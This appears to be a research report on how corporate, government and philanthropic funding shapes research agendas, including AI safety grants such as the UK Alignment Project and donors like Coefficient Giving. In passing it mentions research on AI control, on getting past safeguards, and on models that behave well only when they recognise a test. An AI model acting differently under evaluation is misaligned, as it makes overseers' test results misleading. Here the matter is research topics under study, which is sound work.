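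If company ties were unrelated to topic, about 49% of the papers on each topic should have them. The shares for mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour were close to that. Tied papers were over-represented in research on misinformation sharing, much of which consists of experiments on people who share false headlines. They were scarce in research on platform dynamics, which covers the structure and behaviour of the networks themselves and is more likely to reveal harm from a platform's design.

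Because an algorithm sorted the papers into topics, nobody could draw the boundaries to suit a hypothesis. However, people who work together also tend to cite the same papers. If researchers with company ties mostly work with each other, the algorithm may have partly sorted the papers by who wrote them, which would exaggerate the link between ties and topics. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues have kept the data private to protect the people in it.

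Papers on misinformation sharing received half as many citations on average as papers on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar citation totals. Misinformation sharing received considerably more attention overall in the news and on social media.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues do not claim that company ties caused the difference in topics. The ties may have changed what researchers wanted to study, or the companies may have supported people who already studied users. The data cannot show which explanation is correct. They also cannot show whether prominent scientists attract company ties or the ties help scientists become prominent.

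Access to data could also explain part of the pattern. In their earlier paper on technology research, Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe how companies have let outsiders see some of what users post and share, but very little of how their algorithms choose what to show. A researcher might study users because that data is available, then work with a company to get more of it. The choice of topic would then have led to the tie with the company, but the company would still have influenced that choice by deciding which data to release.

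### Who AI conference papers thank

Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. They counted a paper as company-funded if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. Company-funded papers rose from 4% of the total in 2016 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, public bodies and non-profits funded about half of all papers, and roughly 40% named no funder.

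These figures probably understate the companies' role. A paper written entirely by a company's own staff may have no outside funder to acknowledge, so it counts as unfunded. The unfunded group could therefore include both academics without grants and some of the world's richest laboratories, which makes its average a poor measure of either.

Company-funded papers were cited most, with a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 10 for those without a funder. Gnewuch and Ruas also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high citation impact, compared with 4% and 2% for the other two groups, but this comparison is misleading. They seem to have divided each group's h-index by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number h such that h papers have at least h citations each, and it grows more slowly than the number of papers. The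 smallest group would therefore score highest on this measure even if the typical paper in every group had the same number of citations. The medians don't have this problem, and they are still highest for company-funded papers.

The papers differ little in what they cite. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to ten fields, most of them in computer science, compared with 75% in papers with other funders and 72% in unfunded ones. The ten appear to be the fields that company-funded papers cite most, which would inflate the 77% figure. Papers with public or non-profit funding cited more theoretical work. Company-funded papers also cited newer work, but the average difference from publicly funded papers was only about seven weeks.

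Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers cited one another about two percentage points more than average, while publicly funded and unfunded papers each cited their own group by a larger margin. These figures suggest that company-funded research is the least insular of the three, although Gnewuch and Ruas describe it as more insular.

None of this shows whether companies avoid alignment research, because the categories are as broad as linguistics or signal processing. Comparing safety topics requires much finer categories.

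The data also end in 2022, because the database had no later records for some of the conferences. ChatGPT appeared in November of that year, and Britain's AI Security Institute opened a year later. The study therefore covers a period before most safety institutes existed and before the companies' recent growth. It also leaves out NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, because the database did not include it. Gnewuch and Ruas suggest that companies may have begun to publish elsewhere, such as on their own websites, which would explain the fall after 2020. If so, conference papers since then would be an even less complete record of what companies support.

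### The comparison with tobacco

People who worry about technology companies' influence on research often point to the tobacco industry. In 1954, as evidence linked smoking to lung cancer, the American tobacco companies advertised their concern for public health in more than 400 newspapers and set up a body to fund independent research. By 1986 it had spent over $130m, and its grants had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how lawyers, rather than scientists, usually controlled the funding. The lawyers refused proposals that acknowledged the dangers of smoking and sought projects that might blame lung cancer on something else, such as keeping pet birds.

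Most of the money went to research unrelated to the effects of tobacco on health, including basic research on cancer. So a funder that supports basic research may still be influencing the research agenda.

Abdalla and Abdalla argue that technology companies' funding could have similar effects. They were able to establish whether 149 computer science professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Toronto, Stanford and Berkeley had received grants or awards from a large technology company, and found that 77 (52%) had. Of the 33 who had published on the ethics of AI, 19 (58%) had received such funding.

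But the figure was also 58% (48 out of 83) among all professors who worked on AI, so the companies were no more likely to have funded people who study the harms of AI than AI researchers in general. Abdalla and Abdalla also did not compare what funded and unfunded professors worked on. Their counts show that companies had many opportunities to influence research, but not that research changed as a result.

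Abdalla and Abdalla acknowledge several weaknesses in their comparison of technology companies with tobacco companies. Litigation produced documents that exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but they had no such documents from technology companies and do not claim that these companies set out to influence academia. Most people think technology has done more good than harm, and it is harder to show that an algorithm has damaged society than that smoking has killed someone. They chose the comparison partly for its emotional force, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might sway research. The comparison may persuade readers to take conflicts of interest seriously, but it also encourages them to assume bad intentions.

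The companies' interests differ too. A tobacco company had nothing to gain from proof that smoking kills, but an AI company can gain from learning that its model ignores instructions, because customers want a reliable product. I think the comparison with tobacco works best for findings that would delay a product or bring in regulation, and worst for faults that a company wants to find and can fix.

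Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They report that five of the 17 people who wrote a prominent article calling for evidence-based AI policy had company affiliations that the article did not disclose. The omission is serious, but it does not show that the five would have argued differently without those affiliations.

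### Evidence that companies broaden research

Company funding can also encourage researchers to explore new ideas. *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010) describes a study by James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago, of more than 18,000 articles on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a flowering plant that geneticists use as a standard model. Evans mapped which articles shared themes, methods or citations, then compared the map with the articles' funding sources. Government-funded work clustered around established theories, while company-funded researchers more often tried new combinations of genes or new techniques, or studied biological processes that nobody had investigated.

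Evans's explanation is that other scientists award government grants, so applicants have little reason to stray from theories their colleagues already accept, while companies want discoveries they can use and care less about why those discoveries work. Peer review had a similar effect in Avin's simulation, where reviewers kept steering scientists back to areas the field had already explored.

The finding is good evidence that company funding does not always narrow research. Companies may still prefer applied work, since a project can be both new and applied. Evans also worried that science would lose theoretical depth if government support fell too far. In alignment research, a company might fund a strange new way to control a model without funding any research into why it works.

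Plant biology may also be a poor guide to AI. In Evans's data, government-funded researchers worked at the centre of the field, while companies funded work at its edges. In AI, companies build the leading systems and company-funded papers are cited most, so a researcher who wants to move away from the centre may have to look for funding outside companies.

Companies also give researchers data and equipment that no other sponsor has. On average, the social media papers with company ties had about twice the impact of independent ones, measured by citations and by mentions in policy documents, news and social media. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cannot say how much of this comes from better data and how much from company publicity or the choice of researchers. Some of the papers would not exist without company data, and their subjects might otherwise have gone unstudied. Comparing them with independent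 papers on other subjects misses this benefit.

The benefit often comes with limits on what researchers can study. Bak-Coleman and colleagues' earlier paper describes a project in which Meta agreed to give four laboratories data on its teenage users, but the researchers may not request the specific content those teenagers saw. They can study the effects of time spent on a platform, for example, but not whether posts about dieting do more harm than posts about football. Researchers in another Meta programme waited almost two years for data. After publishing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences.

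### Did the sponsor change the researcher?

All the comparisons of topics share the weakness that sponsors may choose researchers who already have the interests they want to support. This applies to Evans's findings too, because companies may have looked for biologists who were already adventurous rather than making them so.

Suppose a field has 100 researchers, and a company funds 40 of them. Thirty of the 40 study users and ten study platforms. Of the other 60, 24 study users and 36 study platforms. A comparison would find that 75% of the funded researchers study users, against 40% of the rest. Two quite different histories could have produced these numbers:

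| What happened | Funded researchers studying users, before | Funded researchers studying users, after | Others studying users, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company chose people who already studied users | 30 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 24 of 60 |
| The company chose a cross-section, and 14 people switched | 16 of 40 | 30 of 40 | 24 of 60 |

If the company only selected people, its money caused no one to change subject, but if 14 people switched, the money raised the share of the field that studies users from 40% to 54%. A study that uses only the "after" columns cannot distinguish the selection effect from the treatment effect.

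Selection can still affect what the field produces. If company money let each funded researcher write two papers a year while everyone else wrote one, the field would publish 140 papers, and 84 of them would be about users (60 by funded researchers and 24 by the rest). Users would then be the subject of 60% of the papers, although 54% of the researchers study them. In Holman and Bruner's model, the imbalance then grows because productive researchers train more of the newcomers.

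The most useful additional data would be dated career histories showing what researchers studied before their first tie to a company. Bak-Coleman and colleagues already know the years of many of the ties they found, so someone could add those researchers' earlier papers. The histories would have to begin several years before the tie, because researchers may change subject to win a grant. They would not help with researchers whose company funding began when they were students, who have little earlier work to compare.

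Records of unsuccessful applicants would help too. If a company ranked its applicants, researchers could compare those who narrowly won with those who narrowly lost, who should have had similar interests beforehand. Any later difference in their topics would then be mostly an effect of the funding. Meta has published the names of more than a thousand recipients of its awards and fellowships, but this comparison also requires data on the applicants who lost.

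Sudden changes in data access could provide another test. Meta has closed CrowdTangle, a tool many researchers used to study its platforms, and X has ended affordable access to its data for academics. A study could follow the researchers who relied on these sources and compare them with similar researchers who did not. If those who lost access turned to subjects that needed no company data, this would show that access had been shaping their agenda, but not what effect company money has.

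Publication records don't show projects that researchers never proposed because they expected a sponsor to refuse. Draft proposals and confidential interviews might show them. But according to *The 'snowball effect'*, there is little research on how people decide whether to seek company funding, even in fields where researchers have studied the industry closely.

AI safety institutes are young enough to collect much of this information as they go. They could keep dated lists of the projects they considered, including those they dropped and why, and record what their staff worked on before joining. Researchers could then compare an institute's agenda before and after a new sponsor arrived without reconstructing it from published papers.

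## Case evidence from government AI safety institutes

Kearns and colleagues needed documents more than 40 years old to learn how a sugar trade group had influenced a public research programme. The Alignment Project's rules are easier to examine because Britain's AI Security Institute published them when it opened the fund in July 2025. The rules cover who could reject a proposal and what the sponsors could ask for, but they do not show what anyone said in private.

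### Who paid for the Alignment Project

The fund began with just over £15m and had reached £27m by February 2026, when the institute announced the first 60 grants. Four of its 16 backers are companies. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services joined at the start, and OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. Most of the other backers are public bodies, donors or investment funds.

OpenAI gave £5.6m, which is 21% of the total and nearly half of the £12m added after the launch. The companies' combined share must be higher, but the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* doesn't give amounts for the other three.

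The British fund opened with about $20m, which was large for its field. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, had funded about $12m of technical alignment and oversight projects in the previous year, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. A year after the fund opened, Coefficient Giving committed $160m to Resolution alone, more than four times what all 16 of the fund's backers had raised.

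### Who wrote the questions

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out a research agenda with two goals. One is to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. The other, known as AI control, is to stop a system from carrying out such actions even if it attempts them. The agenda groups its research questions by academic discipline and orders them roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical.

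On the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, UK AISI said it had deliberately chosen research areas it thought the field underrated. It listed much more detailed questions for some areas than for others, mainly because its own teams or their collaborators had worked on those areas. Many questions concerned scalable oversight, which seeks ways to supervise AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. UK AISI warned readers not to take the extra detail as a sign of importance, but a proposal is still easier to write for an area with a longer list of open problems. The clearest documented influence on the agenda is therefore the existing work of the institute's researchers, rather than the wishes of a sponsor.

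Companies had a smaller and less direct influence. UK AISI suggested that applicants look for further ideas in lists of problems by Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Redwood Research. Anthropic was already a backer of the fund, so its preferred problems could influence the research the fund supported without anyone pressing for them. But the lists were public, and many applicants would have known them anyway.

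UK AISI also named seven outside advisers to guide the fund's direction and research focus. They include a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, Redwood's chief executive Buck Shlegeris, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, won one of the first grants. The institute had promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards, and Bengio's two roles are not evidence that he had any say in LawZero's grant. In a field this small, it is hard to find expert advisers with no connection to an applicant.

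The short post *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project* describes the agenda as "surprisingly theoretical / broad", with information theory, game theory and cognitive science as examples. This is one reader's impression, but if the company sponsors had pulled the agenda towards their products, one would expect it to be more applied and narrower.

### From 800 proposals to 60

UK AISI's Alignment Project received more than 800 proposals from 466 institutions in 42 countries. After eligibility checks, the institute assigned each short proposal to experts it called "research sponsors", who advised on projects but did not fund them. According to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, a proposal had to satisfy reviewers on all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, whether the results would be usable, and whether the team could deliver.

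The reviewers shortlisted 101 proposals. Each shortlisted applicant then spent a few weeks improving the plan and budget with a research sponsor. A panel that excluded the research sponsors assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the final decision.

Most of the selection happened before the independent panel met, which limited the panel's role as a safeguard. At least 699 proposals failed at the first stage and 41 at the second, so about 94% of the rejections came before the panel saw any proposals. Some of the 699 were probably ineligible. For the rest, the institute and the experts it chose held most of the control rights.

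The institute had used a different order for its earlier Systemic Safety Grants, which dealt with AI's effects on society. Britain's public research funders ran the evaluation. More than 150 external reviewers first reduced the applications to 82, according to UK AISI. An expert panel then assessed these, and the institute chose 20. Outsiders therefore decided which proposals the institute could consider. The Alignment Project reversed this order, with the institute screening proposals before the panel considered them. Specialists may well be better judges of an unusual alignment proposal, but they risk repeatedly favouring familiar kinds of work, as in Avin's simulation.

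### What sponsors could influence

OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of vetted projects the fund could support. The dates fit this account, since full proposals were due on 15 October 2025 and the institute planned to decide in November, while OpenAI announced its grant the following February. Applicants are therefore unlikely to have shaped their proposals to please the company.

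The Alignment Project's rules gave sponsors more power than OpenAI says it used. Under the application guidance, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) adds that only certain funders would accept applications from companies, and that any limits on publication would depend on the funder. Applicants with doubts were to ask the funder before releasing results. The rules do not show whether Anthropic or Amazon Web Services scored any proposals, or whether any sponsor restricted a paper.

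Individual sponsors also seem to have paid for particular projects. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI research institute, reported that two of its researchers would receive their grants from the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. The ELLIS Institute, a German research centre, named the British government's technology department as the source of its grant. The Alignment Project is therefore only partly a pooled fund, because its sponsors share an agenda and reviewers but can keep some say over where their own money goes. A project that one sponsor declines can still be funded by one of the other 15, which gives it some protection.

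A sponsor can change what a fund supports even without a say in which projects are chosen. The average grant was about £450,000, so the original £15m would have paid for roughly 33 projects instead of 60. If the panel ranked the proposals from best to worst, the later money would have paid for numbers 34 to 60. If reviewers also tend to rank theoretical work lower because it is harder to assess, those 27 projects would be more theoretical than the first 33, and the company money would have shifted the fund toward basic research. It would have shifted the fund toward applied research if reviewers tend to rank applied work lower. The reviewers' scores would show which happened.

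OpenAI's stated reasons for giving the money favour basic research. The company says its own alignment work is closely tied to building and releasing its most advanced models, and concentrates on methods that need access to those models and large amounts of computing power. It wants outsiders to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas that may not fit any company's plans, partly in case today's dominant methods stop working. Paying for more research on its own methods would give it little protection if those methods failed.

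OpenAI might also hope for goodwill from the institute, which runs the fund and tests OpenAI's models. But the £5.6m went to outside researchers and was small compared with the institute's £66m annual budget, so losing it would not put the testing staff out of work. The institute depends far more on OpenAI for access to models, which it had to negotiate long before this grant.

### Short grants with monthly payments

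Grants normally range from £50,000 to £1m. UK AISI recommended that projects last six to 24 months, or four to six months if it funded them itself. The recommendation was not strict, since the ELLIS Institute's government grant, which supports five full-time researchers, lasts two years.

Officially, the fund had no preference between theoretical and empirical studies, or between immediate and long-term benefits, but the terms of its grants were less neutral. The funder normally pays recipients monthly, after the work, provided they submit reports based on agreed milestones. If they cannot finish, the funder may end the grant and ask for some of the money back. Recipients can use the grant to employ a doctoral student while the project lasts, but not to fund a full four-year degree.

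Under Manso's model, such terms favour familiar methods. A theorist can reduce this effect by agreeing to milestones such as a draft paper, which UK AISI accepts as a final product, rather than promising a theorem by month nine. But a proposal also had to offer clear, tangible outputs and show that its goals were realistic in the time available. A researcher with a promising question but no idea how long it will take to answer would struggle to write such a proposal honestly. Even the longest grant recommended here lasts no more than half as long as the Howard Hughes investigators took to move ahead of their peers.

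Ownership is less of a problem, because researchers keep the rights to what they invent and the Alignment Project gets a free licence to use it. These terms are much better than the New York University contract that Babina and colleagues describe. Companies that applied to the fund could be offered investment in return for a share in the business, instead of a grant, and those projects may face tighter limits on publication.

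### What the grants paid for

Six of the 60 projects have public descriptions detailed enough to classify. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two of them. This report classifies each project by its main promised output. A mathematical model or proof counts as theory, a working AI system or an experiment on one counts as empirical, and a framework built mainly with the tools of a discipline outside computing and mathematics counts as work in another field.

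| Project | Main product | Class |
|---|---|---|
| LawZero's Scientist AI | A system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them | Empirical |
| Silverstein and Ganguli's optimiser | A test of a more predictable training method at meaningful scale | Empirical |
| ELLIS Institute's work on test awareness | Experiments on whether models can tell that someone is testing them | Empirical |
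| Ben Van Roy's *A Mathematical Model of Misalignment* | A general model of how training can produce a dangerous system | Theory |
| Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris's work on incentives | An economic framework for the rules and institutions around AI systems | Other field |
| John Duchi's *(Mis)aligned Preferences* | Findings on what data AI systems need to reflect honest human preferences | Unclear |

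Empirical work is the largest group, but not all of it is applied. Silverstein and Ganguli's project, for example, uses experiments to do basic research. The ELLIS project has the most immediate use, because every institute that runs safety tests needs to know if a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, which would make the results misleading.

These six projects look more basic than company research, judging by OpenAI's description of its own priorities. Van Roy's model and Bergemann and Morris's economics are the kind of conceptual work that OpenAI hopes outsiders will do. However, the evidence is thin because six projects cannot establish the balance of all 60. The institute also picked three of the six to show the range of its portfolio, so they are probably more varied than a random draw. Finally, the comparison relies on OpenAI's account of its own research rather than a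 count of its projects.

It is unclear how much of this work would have happened without the fund. If the fund drew the economists Bergemann and Morris into alignment research, that is a treatment effect. LawZero was already developing Scientist AI, so its grant looks more like selection. The Alignment Project's five criteria did not include a test for this, although the Challenge Fund, another of the institute's programmes, asks for research that would not happen without its money.

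### The second round

In February 2026 the government promised that a second round would open that summer. By August the institute had written on *The Alignment Project*'s website that applications were closed and that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It did not give a reason on the website.

Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist when the fund opened, had by then begun to lead Resolution. The institute may have lost people it needed to run another round, the sponsors may not have offered more money, or new private funding may have made the programme seem less urgent, but these are guesses. The effect on grantees is easier to see, because a team that started a six-month project in February would have finished in August with no second round to apply to. Tham and colleagues' findings suggest that such a gap could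 cause some teams to lose their junior staff.

### Britain's change from safety to security

Britain's AI Safety Institute opened in 2023, and the government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Critics objected that this excluded harms such as discrimination by AI systems already in use, and some saw the change as a gesture to the new American administration.

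The institute's grant programmes give some idea of what changed. UK AISI's *Grants* describes the Systemic Safety Grants, which date from 2024, as a way to make society more resilient to AI. They funded research on how AI interacts with its social, economic and technical surroundings. The Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025, less than three weeks after the renaming, and offers up to £200,000 per project for work on topics such as cyberattacks, misuse and attempts to get past safeguards. Both programmes mention risks to financial markets, healthcare and energy grids, but the newer one focuses much more on attackers.

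This fits the critics' reading, but the institute must have planned the Challenge Fund before the new name became public. The renaming may therefore have reflected a shift already under way rather than caused one. The description of the older grants also uses the new name, so the institute may have reworded it to suit the new remit.

Alignment research did not suffer in the same way. Five months after the renaming, the institute opened the Alignment Project, with grants of up to five times the Challenge Fund's maximum. Its agenda describes alignment in the government's new terms, referring to AI systems whose actions "pose risks to our collective security". A study of biased hiring software would be harder to describe that way. Political direction seems to have influenced which harms the institute studied more than whether its research was basic or applied. This inference rests on a before-and-after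 comparison, and the institute might have made the same choices under its old name.

Ministers and researchers also justify alignment research differently. The institute warned applicants that future systems could operate in ways people cannot fully understand or control. Announcing the first grants, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called trust one of the biggest barriers to AI adoption and said that alignment research "tackles this head-on". Both reasons can support the same project, but they would lead to different choices if a finding made people trust AI less, or if a theory project offered nothing to reassure users of current products.

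The UK's latest increase in AI funding is mainly for countering threats. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* quotes the government as saying in October 2026 that the economic benefits of AI depend on resilience to "cyber, biological and emerging AI-enabled threats". The article links the growing concern to security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models during testing. EconoTimes calculated in *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) that four security programmes received £415m of the £621m the government itemised, about two-thirds.

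How the institute divides its extra £120m between testing, research and technical standards matters for alignment. Suppose it now spends £10m of its £66m annual budget, or 15%, on alignment. If its annual budget rose by £30m and all the new money went to testing, alignment's share would fall to 10% even though its funding stayed the same. The institute's research agenda would have shifted towards testing, though the alignment team might not notice any pressure.

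### The American centre's three names

The United States set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, presenting the change as a break with censorship and regulation. The centre was to work with companies on voluntary tests, focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assess foreign AI systems. Critics feared that a body with "innovation" in its name would put companies' interests ahead of safety.

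The British institute's priorities also include cyberattacks and biological weapons, so the two governments' stated aims are closer than might be expected from the argument over names. But the British budget is nearly nine times the American one.

The American centre has also had much less stable leadership. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By November the centre had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, although the centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), it still had no permanent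 leader and had stopped publishing its research. Both outlets carried the same Associated Press story, so they count as one source.

The published facts do not establish that the White House silenced the centre. A small organisation without a permanent director may have nobody with the authority to approve a report. The centre's findings may also have become more sensitive, since a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards can help an attacker. The White House may have wanted quick warnings about new models rather than control over the research. The dates of the request and the centre's last publication would help to distinguish between these explanations.

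Whatever the cause, the lack of published results makes the centre's agenda almost impossible to follow. Outsiders cannot count its studies before and after the change in reporting, as researchers have done for sponsored work in other fields. A director would also find it harder to resist political pressure without published results to cite.

Congress could make the centre harder for a commerce secretary to abolish or remake by giving it legal duties. In June 2026 a House committee advanced a bill by Representative Jay Obernolte to establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year. A law could also fix the centre's priorities as they stood in 2026, which would make them harder for a commerce secretary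 to change but also harder for researchers to revise in light of new findings.

Britain's institute depends on ministers too, but some of its dealings with them are public. UK AISI's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) is dated 29 November, and the prime minister's office published it the next day. Unlike informal reporting to the White House, published letters give outsiders a dated record to compare with the institute's next projects, though they do not stop a government from redirecting research.

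## Case evidence from safety groups funded by donors and companies

A safety group funded by donations doesn't depend on ministers or spending reviews, but it may depend heavily on one married couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. They have given away more than $5bn through their foundation, Good Ventures. The foundation has no staff, according to Stanford PACS, a philanthropy centre. The couple work with Coefficient Giving (called Open Philanthropy until November 2025), which they co-founded and Tuna chairs.

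### One donor's share

Coefficient Giving committed $168m to technical AI safety, security and the training of newcomers in 2024, and $351m in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1bn in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352m, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) compares these sums with those of 12 other funders. Manifund is a small grant-making platform, and many of its figures are best guesses from public statements. The last column below shows each funder's share of the $1,852m that all 13 are expected to give in 2026.

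| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Share of 2026 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100m | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | 2% |
| Six smaller funders | $32m | $93m | 5% |

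By the same method, Coefficient Giving supplied 72% of the money in 2025. That share is based on Manifund's figure of $409m for Coefficient Giving's contribution, which includes a fund for other global catastrophes. With Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351m, the share is 69%.

The fall to 54% depends partly on Manifund's estimate of $250m from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The foundation had not published a list of its AI safety grants by November 2026. Without that money, Coefficient Giving's share would be 62%.

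These are shares of philanthropic money for AI safety as a whole, including policy work and training. They leave out spending by governments and by the companies' own safety teams, and they don't show who pays for alignment research in particular. Some money is counted twice because funders on the list give to each other.

The number of funders overstates how many independent donors there are. SFF began with money from one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, but Moskovitz provided 46% of its main round in 2026. He also funds Lightcone Commons, where part-time evaluators advise several donors at once. However, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that more than $200m of the money it directed that year, around a fifth of its giving across all causes, came from donors other than Good Ventures. Good Ventures therefore supplies only part of the money whose use Coefficient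 Giving decides, and those decisions matter more for a research agenda than the source of the money.

A group with varied sponsors can still depend on few sources of money. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five principal supporters of FAR.AI, a non-profit research group. They include Coefficient Giving, SFF and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research centre founded partly with money from Open Philanthropy.

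### Steering without instructions

A large donor can influence researchers most openly by publishing a list of what it wants. In November 2023 Open Philanthropy invited proposals for benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI agents. The next year, 68% of its $28m in recorded technical safety grants went to evaluations and benchmarking, according to Longterm Wiki, a site that uses an AI model to check claims against their sources. The $28m is only a small part of the $168m that the donor counts for 2024, so the 68% does not describe all its safety work. But that one call for proposals could explain most of the focus on evaluations and benchmarking within its technical research grants.

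The emphasis on benchmarks did not last. In 2025 the donor offered roughly $40m for proposals in 21 research areas, according to Longterm Wiki. A researcher who had switched to benchmarks to suit the first call might have done better to wait for the 2025 call.

In September 2026 the donor also asked people to start new organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns" and lists initiatives for founders. Funding ranges from $200,000 to more than $200m. According to Manifund, software filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI, so no person would read a proposal about biased hiring tools. As with its grant for mathematicians, the donor hopes to bring new people into the field, in this case from AI companies.

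Most of the donor's grants, however, come from its own research rather than from applications. An outsider has to guess what would interest it, and guessing can distort an agenda even when the donor is open to persuasion. Suppose that Ruth, the theorist, has time to write up one project. She thinks her theory project is worth twice as much as a testing project, but she gives it a 20% chance of funding, against 50% for testing. If there is only one donor, the expected values are

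theory: 0.2 × 2 = 0.4

testing: 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

so she proposes the testing project. Now suppose there are three donors with the same tastes, who decide independently, and she can send all of them the same proposal. The chance that at least one says yes is 1 − 0.8³ = 49% for theory and 1 − 0.5³ = 88% for testing. The expected values become 0.98 and 0.88, and she proposes the theory project.

The donors' preferences are the same in both cases. With only one donor, the donor never receives the theory proposal and may conclude from its files that nobody wants to do theory. Having three donors helps only if they judge separately, because if all of them ask the same adviser, Ruth still has only one chance.

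Renewals give a dominant donor influence over groups it already supports. Coefficient Giving's current three-year grant to Epoch AI is more than double what it gave in the previous four years, raising its yearly funding from less than $8.5m to about $23m. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity. A group that has hired on this scale will consider carefully what its main donor wants before the grant ends, because few others could replace $23m a year.

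The donor says it backs teams it believes in and lets them grow. Its staff encourage grantees to spend more on computing power and salaries, and to return with bigger plans. It still expects to reject many good proposals in favour of its "most important bets". It also says powerful AI may arrive within a few years, and has a team that plans for this possibility, while its other AI teams spread their work across shorter and longer timelines. If the donor became confident of the early date, it would have reason to drop theoretical research that needs ten years. Because it provides over half the money, its forecast would matter to the whole field.

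Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its giving. Manifund estimates that about 75 Coefficient Giving staff work on AI safety, or one for every $13m Coefficient Giving expects to give in 2026. Approving one $20m grant takes far less time than investigating a hundred $200,000 grants, which favours established teams that can absorb large sums.

People who have dealt with the donors give mixed accounts of them. Joe Carlsmith worked for Open Philanthropy for almost seven years, on a team that examined the beliefs behind its priorities, such as how soon powerful AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes an environment "so supportive of genuine inquiry" and a donor that made room for his independent writing. As an employee with a secure salary, though, he did not depend on having a grant renewed.

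In 2024 Good Ventures withdrew from several areas that made up less than 5% of its giving. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the discussion site LessWrong, said that Open Philanthropy would no longer fund his organisation. The change was small for the donor, but the organisation lost a main sponsor. The break was not permanent, as Habryka later announced Lightcone Commons with Moskovitz among the first round's funders.

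Even a fund that publishes its plans can be hard to predict. SFF estimated that the "Freedom" track of its 2026 round would distribute $2m to $4m, but the track distributed $31m. The chief executive of the company that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delay, and that some applications recommended by evaluators had failed. The company does not want to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame public discussion of AI. In October SFF withdrew a recommended grant to an alignment researcher, citing public statements it found objectionable. These conditions concern what grantees say rather than what they study, but they might still matter to a researcher who wants to criticise AI companies harshly in public.

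### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 with money from the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its founders. By August it had awarded about $32m for AI safety, roughly what SFF gave to the subject in all of 2023. The grants included $5m for Ought, a non-profit building an AI research assistant, and $1.5m for alignment theory at Cornell University. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund closed. Some grantees never received the money they were promised, and others had to return grants they had already received.

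Money was plainly the cause here. Like the sudden cuts that Babina and colleagues studied, the collapse had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research. But nobody has followed the fund's grantees and a comparison group to see whether they changed subject, left the field or found other support.

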